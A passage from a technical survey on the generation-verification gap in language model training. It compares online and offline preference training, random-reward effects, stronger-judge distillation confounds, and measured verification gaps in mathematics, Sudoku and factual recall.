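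Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, but Shao and colleagues suggest that the updates don't cancel because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the upper limit, while the lower limit still restricts how far it can fall. Clipping can therefore favor what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this included reasoning in code, which may have helped on these problems. Other researchers calculate that the effect is too small to explain the gains.

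Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards trigger the recall of memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when training used newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved performance steadily, and reversed rewards made it collapse. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the score it had reached when the best of 16 attempts counted.

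Prompt format may also contribute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that leaving out a standard instruction can substantially change the starting score of Qwen-Math models. A model that only learned the right format would then appear to have learned mathematics.

Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards also improved results on newly generated problems. They compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one saved at the end of general pretraining and one saved slightly later, after it had begun training on more task-focused data. Both learned from the same answers and random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 13.7.

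Another test used random tokens in place of the questions. A still later version of the model started at 20.5% accuracy on real problems. Its best run reached 68.5% when the prompt kept an instruction to solve a math problem, but accuracy never rose above 23% without the instruction. Since the prompts contained no actual problems, the training could not have taught the model to solve particular ones and must have drawn out abilities it already had. However, 68.5% was the best of 32 runs, and identifying that run requires an answer key.

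Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the average gains from them cannot come from checking answers. A Qwen2.5-Math model's improvement on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the verifier, unless researchers also train a copy with random rewards and the copy improves less. The effect depends on the task as well as the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle.

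Random rewards probably don't explain the summarization results. Online training there added nothing when it used the hidden-reference reward model, which may have been little better than guessing.

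## Comparisons of training methods in mathematics, code and dialogue

The summarization experiments covered one task and small generators. Other researchers have used larger models to compare training methods on mathematics, code and general requests, keeping most other conditions the same. They mostly wanted to find an efficient method that works well, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether checking answers is easier than producing them.

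### New answers during training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that generates the training answers. All their runs start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. A copy of the model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier scores them, and DPO trains the model on one good and one bad answer. In offline training, the copy keeps the starting weights throughout. In online training, it receives the model's latest weights after every step, and in semi-online training, it receives them every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

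For mathematics, the verifier is a program that compares the final answer with an answer key and recognizes equivalent forms. For each problem, DPO gets one correct answer and one incorrect answer, both chosen at random. If all the answers to a problem are correct, or all are incorrect, there is no pair and the step skips that problem.

For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an openly available reward model, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair.

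They tested the mathematics models on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems. They tested the chat models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The AlpacaEval scores correct for judges' preference for long answers. Two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, scored everything:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
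|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

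Online DPO beats offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 and by 29.9 on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4-1106 judge. GRPO does about as well as online DPO, so the choice of update rule matters much less than the source of the answers. In mathematics, answers from a copy of the model up to 100 steps out of date work as well as answers from the current model. In chat, training with a 100-step lag was too unstable, but a lag of 5 or 10 steps gave most of the benefit.

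These results are easy to misread next to those of Swamy and colleagues, because the two groups use "online" differently. In Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments, "online" training used a single batch of summaries from the starting model, ranked by a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues call essentially the same arrangement "offline". Their offline and online runs both learn from the same verifier, so the differences in the table measure the benefit of sampling again as the model changes, not the benefit of having a verifier.

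Sampling again could help because the model starts to make new mistakes as it trains, and the old answers don't include them. This fits the coverage argument for online training, but it is also compatible with the proper-learning hypothesis, since a verifier that generalizes well can judge answers unlike those seen earlier in training. The study doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

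### Why chat seems to gain more

The difference between offline and online training looks six times as large in chat as in mathematics. This is surprising if the advantage of online training depends on how easy answers are to check, since only the mathematics problems come with an answer key.

A point of accuracy and a point of win rate measure different things. If every answer a model gives becomes slightly better, its accuracy in mathematics rises only if some wrong answers become right. But its win rate rises whenever an answer becomes better than the reference model's, so a slight improvement could win most of the comparisons if the two models started out nearly equal.

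A fairer comparison uses the share of online training's improvement over the starting model that offline training also achieves. On Math500, offline DPO gains 6.3 points and online DPO gains 11.3, so the share is 56%. On problems held out from NuminaMath, the dataset that supplied the training problems, it is 44%. On AlpacaEval it is 46% with one judge and 44% with the other, and on Arena-Hard it is 24% or 46%, depending on the judge. This measure shows no clear difference between mathematics and chat. A ratio isn't a perfect common scale either, but it shows that the raw numbers cannot support a claim that online training matters more where no program can check the answer.

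The training settings also differed between the two tasks:

- The chat runs took 1,500 steps with 32 prompts each, which amounts to 48 passes over the same 1,000 requests. The mathematics runs drew on more than 250,000 problems. If the offline chat run reused stored answers on each pass, as offline training usually does, it had much less variety to learn from.
- The penalty for drifting from the reference model was ten times as strong in the DPO runs for mathematics, so the chat models had more freedom to change.
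- In chat, there is always a best and a worst answer to form a pair. In mathematics, a problem stops contributing once the model always gets it right.
- In mathematics, the online DPO runs regularly replaced the reference model with a newer one, while the offline run kept the original. Without this replacement, online training sometimes collapsed into very short answers. The mathematics comparison therefore changes two things at once.

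The chat scores may also overstate the improvement. Online training optimizes harder against the reward model, so it gains more from any bias the reward model shares with the judges. Answers grew longer during online chat training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's preference for length. They used a length-adjusted score to choose which version of each model to keep, but that may not remove other shared biases. The advantage of online over offline training also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o replaces GPT-4-1106, the advantage falls from 29.9 to 21.8 points on AlpacaEval and from 23.4 to 12.2 on Arena-Hard.

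The reward model's scores clearly don't measure everything. After online training on chat alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together, with a separate verifier for each, avoided this drop. The resulting model scored 57.3% on Math500. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 57.1, compared with 50.4 for the model trained on chat alone.

### Training models to judge code

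*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) compares online and offline training on code for models that judge programs rather than write them. Each task gives the model a competitive programming problem and two to five candidate solutions, exactly one of which passes every test. The model has to pick the correct one by reasoning about the programs without running them. The recorded test results serve as the verifier for its choice.

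Each method trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 such lists, using the same number of updates. The evaluation averaged accuracy over four kinds of data: lists like those in training, programs by stronger models, wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of their tests, and programs with edits designed to mislead a judge. Random guessing would get 32%.

The largest GRPO judge averaged 80.5%, 6.65 points higher than the largest DPO judge. At the smallest size, the difference was 23.27 points. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that online training matters most for small judges.

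Most of the 23-point accuracy gap between the smallest judges seems to come from the DPO judge's failure to state an answer. After DPO training, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, and the evaluation counted unreadable verdicts as wrong. It averaged about 21% accuracy overall but roughly 49% on its readable verdicts, though these may have come mainly from easier lists. The GRPO judge of the same size averaged 44% overall, and its training penalized badly formatted verdicts directly. When the DPO judge could vote over eight attempts, which made a readable verdict more likely, it almost caught up with a partly online version of GRPO.

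The gap between online and offline training thus narrows with model size partly because small models break down under offline training. The 6.65-point gap at 14 billion parameters is a better estimate of what online training adds when both methods work, but it depends on the test. On the lists with nearly correct programs, the 14-billion-parameter DPO judge scored 67.6% and the GRPO judge 66.8%, and the DPO judge cost about a fifth as much to train.

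*Aletheia* also tests a partly online version of GRPO, which samples a large batch and makes several updates before sampling again. It reached only 75.3% at the largest size, about 5 points below fully online GRPO, whereas the semi-online DPO runs of Lanchantin and colleagues lost almost nothing. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from their models' extended reasoning and their improved version of GRPO. The update rule may matter too, since DPO doesn't depend on how its samples were generated, while GRPO works best with samples from the current model.

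The other comparison is with RAFT, a method that samples verdicts during training and imitates only the correct ones. It ended up about 12.6 points behind GRPO at every size. Both methods use the same verifier and the model's own samples, so the difference comes from how they use the verifier's rejections. This result fits the earlier point that correct examples alone don't show a learner what to avoid.

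These results are weak evidence about writing code, where a model has to produce a whole program instead of choosing a number from one to five. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested how useful their judges are to a model that writes programs. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each of 1,055 problems, and each judge picked one solution per problem. A random choice was correct 15.6% of the time, and choosing by running the programs would have been correct 26.2% of the time. The 21 judges chose correctly between 16.6% and 24.8% of the time. A good judge can therefore provide most of the gain that running the programs would, but some of these judges are twice the size of the model that wrote the solutions, a confound discussed later in this section.

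### Keeping the samples fresh and removing the reward model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of the two-stage route. It collects preferences on fresh answers in both conditions but uses a reward model in only one. The answers come from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The prompts are single requests of the kind people make to a chat assistant, including writing, coding, mathematics and summarization, so the study does not cover conversations with several turns.

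The human preferences are simulated. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, scores two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, and a random draw with that probability selects the preferred answer.

In the online method with a reward model, each round has these steps:

1. The generator writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
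2. The simulated person compares two of the 16 for each prompt.
3. The reward model, which is about as large as the generator, learns from these 64 choices.
4. The generator trains on the compared pairs, and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers.
5. It then writes answers to 64 more prompts, and trains on the best two and worst two according to the reward model, with no new choices from the simulated person.

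Asghari and colleagues' best method without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF, which fits a reward model once to comparisons of the starting model's answers. But it fell well short of online RLHF with a reward model. Collecting preferences on fresh answers therefore helped even without a reward model, and adding one helped further.

This comparison is more relevant to the original puzzle than the earlier ones, because fresh samples cannot explain the second improvement. The steps above suggest that it occurs because the reward model generalizes from each choice by the simulated person to other answers and prompts, although the choice applies directly to only one pair of answers. Each round provides 64 choices and about 256 distinct pairs to train on. As in the earlier maze example, computation makes up for missing comparisons.

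This result calls for caution because Asghari and colleagues show it as a single set of curves and say little about the methods without a reward model. They probably put more effort into the method they were developing, which needed a small positive number added to every training signal to keep it from collapsing late in training. The simulated preferences may also favor reward models, because they follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and real people's choices may not. The same simulator judged the final models, so the study doesn't show how real people would rate them.

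### When demonstrations do most of the work

Training against a verifier doesn't always add much. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 1,200 correct answers, then trained it further with GRPO. To diagnose a failure in an AI training job, the model reads a faulty configuration and log excerpts, then returns the fault, some calculated quantities and corrected settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit.

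The average scores, out of 100, were as follows:

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with new wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| SFT only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Before the main run, Sagtani and Garg specified two categories of task where they would look for an improvement. On the hard tasks in these categories, GRPO added 0.22 points after SFT, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51. This interval includes zero, so there may have been no improvement. On the tasks with new wording and variants, GRPO added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68.

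Checking was as easy as possible here, since a program with the right values did it instantly, and scores on the hard tasks could still improve by about 17 points. But the model's answers hardly varied. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where it didn't already get full marks, three attempts received the same score. GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all make the same mistake. In Setlur and colleagues' theory, too, the advantage of a verifier depends on varied solutions.

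The methods also give the model different information. A demonstration provides a complete correct answer, while a score only rates an answer the model already produced. The demonstrations in this experiment were perfect because the program that generated the tasks also generated their solutions. Good demonstrations are harder to get for most real tasks.

Sagtani and Garg rightly limit their conclusion to the scale of the experiment. GRPO ran for only 60 steps at a low learning rate, with a single random seed, and the whole study cost less than nine dollars. Longer training, a larger model or weaker demonstrations could change the result.

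In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that online training is also unnecessary for "deep research" agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web many times. These searches make online training slow and expensive. In a trial run, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Zhou and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 33,000 recorded searches, then used DPO to train it on 21,000 preference pairs.

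Their agent scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese. WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained partly online, scored 25.5%. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size as their agent and was trained online, scored 31.8%. Across six benchmarks, their agent and WebExplorer-8B each scored higher than the other on three. The three agents were trained on different data, and WebSailor-32B also started from a different model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of online training.

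Comparisons of a single agent before and after online training are more informative, and Zhou and colleagues list two. WebSailor-v2's score on BrowseComp-ZH rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, while DeepDive-9B's fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. Offline DPO raised OffSeeker's score on the same benchmark by 2.4 points. Online training can therefore greatly improve performance on these tasks, but doesn't always.

OffSeeker also relied on a verifier, but before training instead of during it. Proprietary models produced the recorded searches, which Zhou and colleagues filtered for correct answers. They then made the preference pairs by having a powerful language model score the agent's own attempts. OffSeeker shows that offline training can produce a competitive agent when stronger models supply good data.

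### When the verifier is stronger than the generator

The main confound in this literature is the use of judges that are stronger than the generator. Suppose a 1.7-billion-parameter generator improves when a 32-billion-parameter model judges its answers. This may be because checking is easier than producing, but it may also be because the larger model can solve problems that the smaller one cannot. The larger model can then solve each problem itself and accept only answers that match its own, like the perfect generator in Chandak and colleagues' analysis.

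Training a generator on a larger model's verdicts gradually transfers the larger model's knowledge to it. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation usually involves imitating the stronger model's answers, and learning from verdicts can be slower. Because of this transfer, the generator can improve even on a task where checking an answer is just as hard as producing one, so improvement alone isn't evidence of a generation-verification gap.

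Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, make it possible to look at this confound in some detail. They trained a Qwen3 generator with 1.7 billion parameters on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated for a simple program to check. Language models judged the answers instead, reasoning in writing before giving a score. In some runs the judge also saw the correct answer. These are the generators' average scores on five mathematics competitions:

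| Judge during training | Judge doesn't see the correct answer | Judge sees the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| 1.7 billion, trained to judge | 37.8 | – |
| 32 billion parameters | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| 32 billion, trained to judge | 43.4 | 43.2 |

Replacing the small judge with the large one adds 3.0 points when neither sees the correct answer, but only 0.5 when both do. This is consistent with the large judge's main advantage being its ability to work out more of the answers itself. If so, much of the benefit of a larger judge is distillation.

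The evidence is inconclusive, though. Giving the large judge the correct answer made its judgments about 16 points more accurate, but the generator trained with that judge did no better. Each competition of this kind has only about 30 problems, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

The judges trained for the task also bring in knowledge from another model, since their training labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. Training on these labels improved the large judge but not the small one. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a "generator-verifier gap" is essential for this kind of training. They use the term to mean that the judge should be a stronger model than the generator, not that checking is easier than producing.

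A judge's strength depends on more than its size. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has almost five times as many parameters as the generator, but using it as the judge left the average at 35.7. Athene-RM-8B, the reward model that worked well for chat in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, lowered it to 29.8. A judge also has to suit the generator. When the 32-billion-parameter judge was trained on other models' answers instead of the generator's own, the result fell from 43.4 to about 41, slightly below what the same judge achieved without special training.

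The rise from 35.2 to 38.8 is the most useful result for judging whether checking is easier than producing. The judge was the same model as the generator and saw no correct answers, so distillation from a stronger model or an answer key cannot explain the gain. Checking may have been easier for this model than producing answers, or training may have sharpened its existing tendencies, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But the judge reasoned at length before scoring, while the generator wrote its training answers without extended reasoning, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation, which might have helped the generator too.

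A judge of the same size as the model also helped with general requests. The 1.7-billion-parameter model compared pairs of its own answers and scored each one from 0 to 10. Training on these scores raised its AlpacaEval result from 27.8% to 41.4% without extended reasoning, and from 37.5% to 43.9% with it. Training with either of two specialized 8-billion-parameter reward models gave worse results in both cases. GPT-4o judged the results, so they too may reflect biases that the two judges share, but the training didn't depend on a stronger verifier.

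To help separate distillation from a true gap between checking and producing answers, researchers could also have the large model write its own solutions to the training problems and train a copy of the generator to imitate them. Whole solutions should transfer more knowledge than verdicts, so if the generator trained on verdicts still did better, distillation alone would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could instead keep the verifier as weak as the generator, as Swamy and colleagues did by building both from the same model and comparisons.

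### What each comparison held fixed

The confound affects the studies unequally. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the preferences came from a larger model. The generators trained with and without a reward model both learned from the larger model, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise used the same verifier for online and offline training. In *OffSeeker*, stronger models shaped nearly all the training data.

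None of these studies compared a model's accuracy at checking answers with its accuracy at producing them on the same problems. They therefore cannot show whether verifier-based training helps more on tasks where the difference between the two is larger.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Verifier | Measured the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | How often the model supplying the answers was updated; DPO or GRPO | Starting model, source of prompts, verifier | Answer key for mathematics; 8-billion-parameter reward model for chat | No |
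| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Online or offline training; use of wrong verdicts | Starting models, problems, number of updates | Recorded test results | No, only accuracy at judging code |
| Asghari and colleagues | Use of a reward model; when preferences were collected | Starting model, prompts, simulated person | Reward model about as large as the generator | No |
| Sagtani and Garg | GRPO added after SFT | Starting model, type of task, grading program | Program with partial credit | No |
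| Zhou and colleagues | Offline agent compared with published online agents | Benchmarks | Strong language model that scored attempts before training | No |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Size and training of the judge; access to the correct answer | Starting model, training problems | Language models with 1.7 to 120 billion parameters | No, only the judges' accuracy |

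## Measurements of the gap in mathematics, puzzles and factual questions

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the generation-verification gap for a wide range of language models. It defines the gap as the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers, averaged over questions. This definition closely resembles the "verifier gain" of Lu and colleagues. The verifier can be the generator itself or another model.

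Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. The gap is the 24-point increase over the original 40%. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides this increase by the model's original error rate, giving 24/60, or 0.40.

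In general, if the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The gap is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero if p is 0 or 1, however good the verifier is, because the generator's answers are then all wrong or all right. Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different gaps. With the verifier in the example, a model with a 40% chance of getting each question right gains 24 points, while a model that always gets the same 40% of questions right and the rest wrong gains nothing.

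### Mathematics and model size

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. For mathematics they used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH. They tried several ways of judging. In one, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" is the score. In another, it writes a short justification and a score from 1 to 10. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models when they judged their own answers, with accuracy in percent and gaps in points:

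| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap | GSM8K relative gap | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 2.8 | 0.10 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.1 | 0.14 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

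The GSM8K columns use written scores and keep answers that score at least 8. The smallest model barely gains, although it solves a quarter of the problems. Among the others, the relative gap grows with size, but the absolute gap doesn't. Song and colleagues conclude that the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute, provided the judging method is reliable. Their results include exceptions, such as Qwen-1.5, whose relative gap at the same threshold falls from 0.07 at 4 billion parameters to 0.06 at 7 billion. The trend also disappeared in two of the three families of fine-tuned models they tried, so it is a weak guide to the models people use.

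Even the larger gaps on GSM8K are modest, partly because the models graded their own answers leniently. In every score distribution that Song and colleagues plotted, the most common score was 10 out of 10. The judging methods also made different mistakes, so combining them helped. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.3 points with the "Correct" label, 2.8 with written scores, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

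### Pairing different generators and verifiers

When Song and colleagues kept the generator fixed, larger verifiers produced larger gaps. When they kept the verifier fixed, stronger generators produced smaller ones.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons behind this pattern. They used 15 fine-tuned models as both generators and verifiers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They measured separately how often a verifier accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones.

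The difficulty of a problem mainly affected how often verifiers accepted right answers. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, which is the method that Chandak and colleagues described for questions with one correct answer. On hard problems, this led them to reject right answers that disagreed with their own wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues examined wrongly rejected answers to hard problems and found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39% of cases. A verifier that works this way needs the same ability as a generator, so it has little advantage when the problem is hard.

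The strength of the generator mainly affected how often verifiers rejected wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which is easy to notice. Stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

The gap depends heavily on what share of wrong answers the verifier rejects. Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. The formula gives a gap of about 17 points if the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong answers, but less than 2 points if it rejects 17% of them.

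Weaker generators can therefore gain more from the same verifier. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points less accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. GPT-4o could solve many of these problems itself, so the smaller gap is partly due to a stronger model's knowledge, as in the training experiments with large judges. Still, the result suggests that a verifier that works well today may not keep doing so as generators improve.

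### Sudoku

Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, each with one solution, and had them reason in writing both to solve and to check. Most models gained nothing from checking, even though solving large Sudoku grids is NP-hard and checking them is fast.

The exceptions were all large models. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles on an average attempt, but 25.8% of the answers it accepted were right. Filtering also raised accuracy from 1.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1 70B and from 2.0% to just over 3% for Qwen-1.5 72B. But it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3 70B and Llama-2 70B, which are about as large. Llama-2 70B fell from 0.9% to zero.

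Complexity theory has little bearing on four-by-four sudoku, because there are only 288 valid ways to fill the grid and a program can solve any puzzle by trying them all. Checking a solution is simpler still, but most of the models evidently could not do it reliably. Song and colleagues suggest that during pretraining the models had seen many examples of people checking mathematics, but few of people checking sudoku. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

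The gap is therefore missing because these models have trouble checking the grids, which an ordinary program could do easily. If a program did the checking, every accepted answer would be right, and even a model that solves 1% of puzzles could gain a lot from repeated attempts.

### Factual questions

Song and colleagues expected no gap on factual questions, because they thought recalling an answer and checking it both depend on whether the model has learned the fact. They tested this on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, using the probability of the label "Correct" as the score. No model gained as much as one point, and some lost up to two.

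Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, in *The Future of Facts*, argue that a factual gap does exist, but only for facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times. Nobody knows how often a real fact appears in a model's pretraining data, so they invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, they tested three things:

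- **Recall:** the model names the cure for the disease.
- **Acceptance:** the model confirms the right answer when someone supplies it.
- **Rejection:** the model rejects a wrong answer when someone supplies it.

The training data contained only statements, with no questions of these kinds. Checking accuracy is the average of the acceptance and rejection rates, so guessing gets 50%.

All eight models learned to check the facts before they could recall them. At first they could do neither. Later, their checking was well above chance while their recall was still near zero. With more training, both usually became reliable and the gap closed, although one of the smallest models kept a gap throughout. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed.

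When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts from Wikipedia, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly and leveled off. In another test, they changed the answers in the training sentences without stating that the old answers were wrong. The models soon gave the new answer when asked for an answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

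These results would make sense if checking relied partly on familiarity. A model that has seen two names together might accept the pair before it can produce one name from the other. After an update, it has seen the disease with both drugs, so both seem right. Familiarity is enough to reject an answer the model has never seen in that context, but not to tell a current answer from an outdated one.

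### Facts in larger models

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on facts from 2002 to 2024 that receive different amounts of coverage. The facts were closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers. They made wrong answers by altering the true ones, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points.

Old lottery numbers were mostly in the first stage, where models could neither recall nor check them. Older basketball scores were often in the middle stage, and recent stock values in the last. The order matches the experiment with invented facts, although coverage here was roughly estimated rather than controlled.

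The average results need more care, because checking accuracy starts at 50% and recall starts near zero. Suppose a model either knows a fact, and so can both recall and check it, or doesn't know it and flips a coin when asked to check. If it recalls 45% of the facts, its checking accuracy should be 45% plus half of the remaining 55%, or 72.5%. This simple assumption predicts the averages well:

| Model | Recall | Checking | Checking predicted from recall |
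|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The averages are therefore no evidence that these models recognize facts they cannot recall. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap is wider in smaller models, but they subtract recall accuracy from checking accuracy without correcting for guessing. GPT 5.4 nano recalled essentially none of the facts, and its checking accuracy was 39%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, yet its gap of 39 points is the largest in the comparison.

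The middle stage provides better evidence. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled half of the scores. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its checking accuracy was thus 84%, compared with the 75% expected if it knew half of the scores and guessed on the rest. Partial knowledge could explain the difference, since a model that remembers a score only roughly cannot state it exactly but can reject one that is eight points off.

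When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, its recall stayed at 45%. The model accepted more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones.

They looked for the multi-verse state in these models with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in the previous or following week than at rejecting another song from the top ten. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect was about the same for earlier and later weeks, which looks more like confusion about dates than failure to discard old information. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks than from later ones, as the multi-verse explanation predicts.

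### How both factual results can hold

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song's models had already seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for the gap to close. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the best model answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

The two groups also tested different abilities. In *The Future of Facts*, the wrong answers came from outside the model, while Song and colleagues had models judge answers they had written themselves. Suppose a treaty dates from 1878, and a model answers "1878" 30% of the time and "1876" the other 70%. If it accepts 1878 and rejects a supplied wrong answer such as 1921, it gets full marks on the first kind of test. But it probably also accepts 1876, the answer it gives most often. If so, filtering its own answers removes nothing, and the gap is zero.

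Low recall can also make a gap hard to detect. In the middle stage, a model may give the right answer only 1% of the time. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, filtering raises its accuracy to just 2.6%. And if a model gives the same answer to a factual question every time, a verifier has no alternatives to choose from.

The models and prompts also differed. Song and colleagues asked base models for a one-word verdict, while Davidson and colleagues had fine-tuned models reason first. To find out which difference matters most, researchers could take models that have just learned to recognize the invented facts and have them filter their own answers. Davidson and colleagues defined this case separately but did not test it.

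The evidence so far suggests that a model can help someone choose between two supplied answers even when it cannot reliably give the answer itself. There is much less reason to think it can correct its own factual mistakes.

### Whether learning to solve improves checking

If checking and producing use the same ability, training one should improve the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in mathematics. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One copy was rewarded for solving problems. The other also wrote solutions, but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether a solution was right. An answer key determined the rewards for both copies.

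The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy at judging solutions by another model:

| Parameters | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check | Checking, before training | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
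| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

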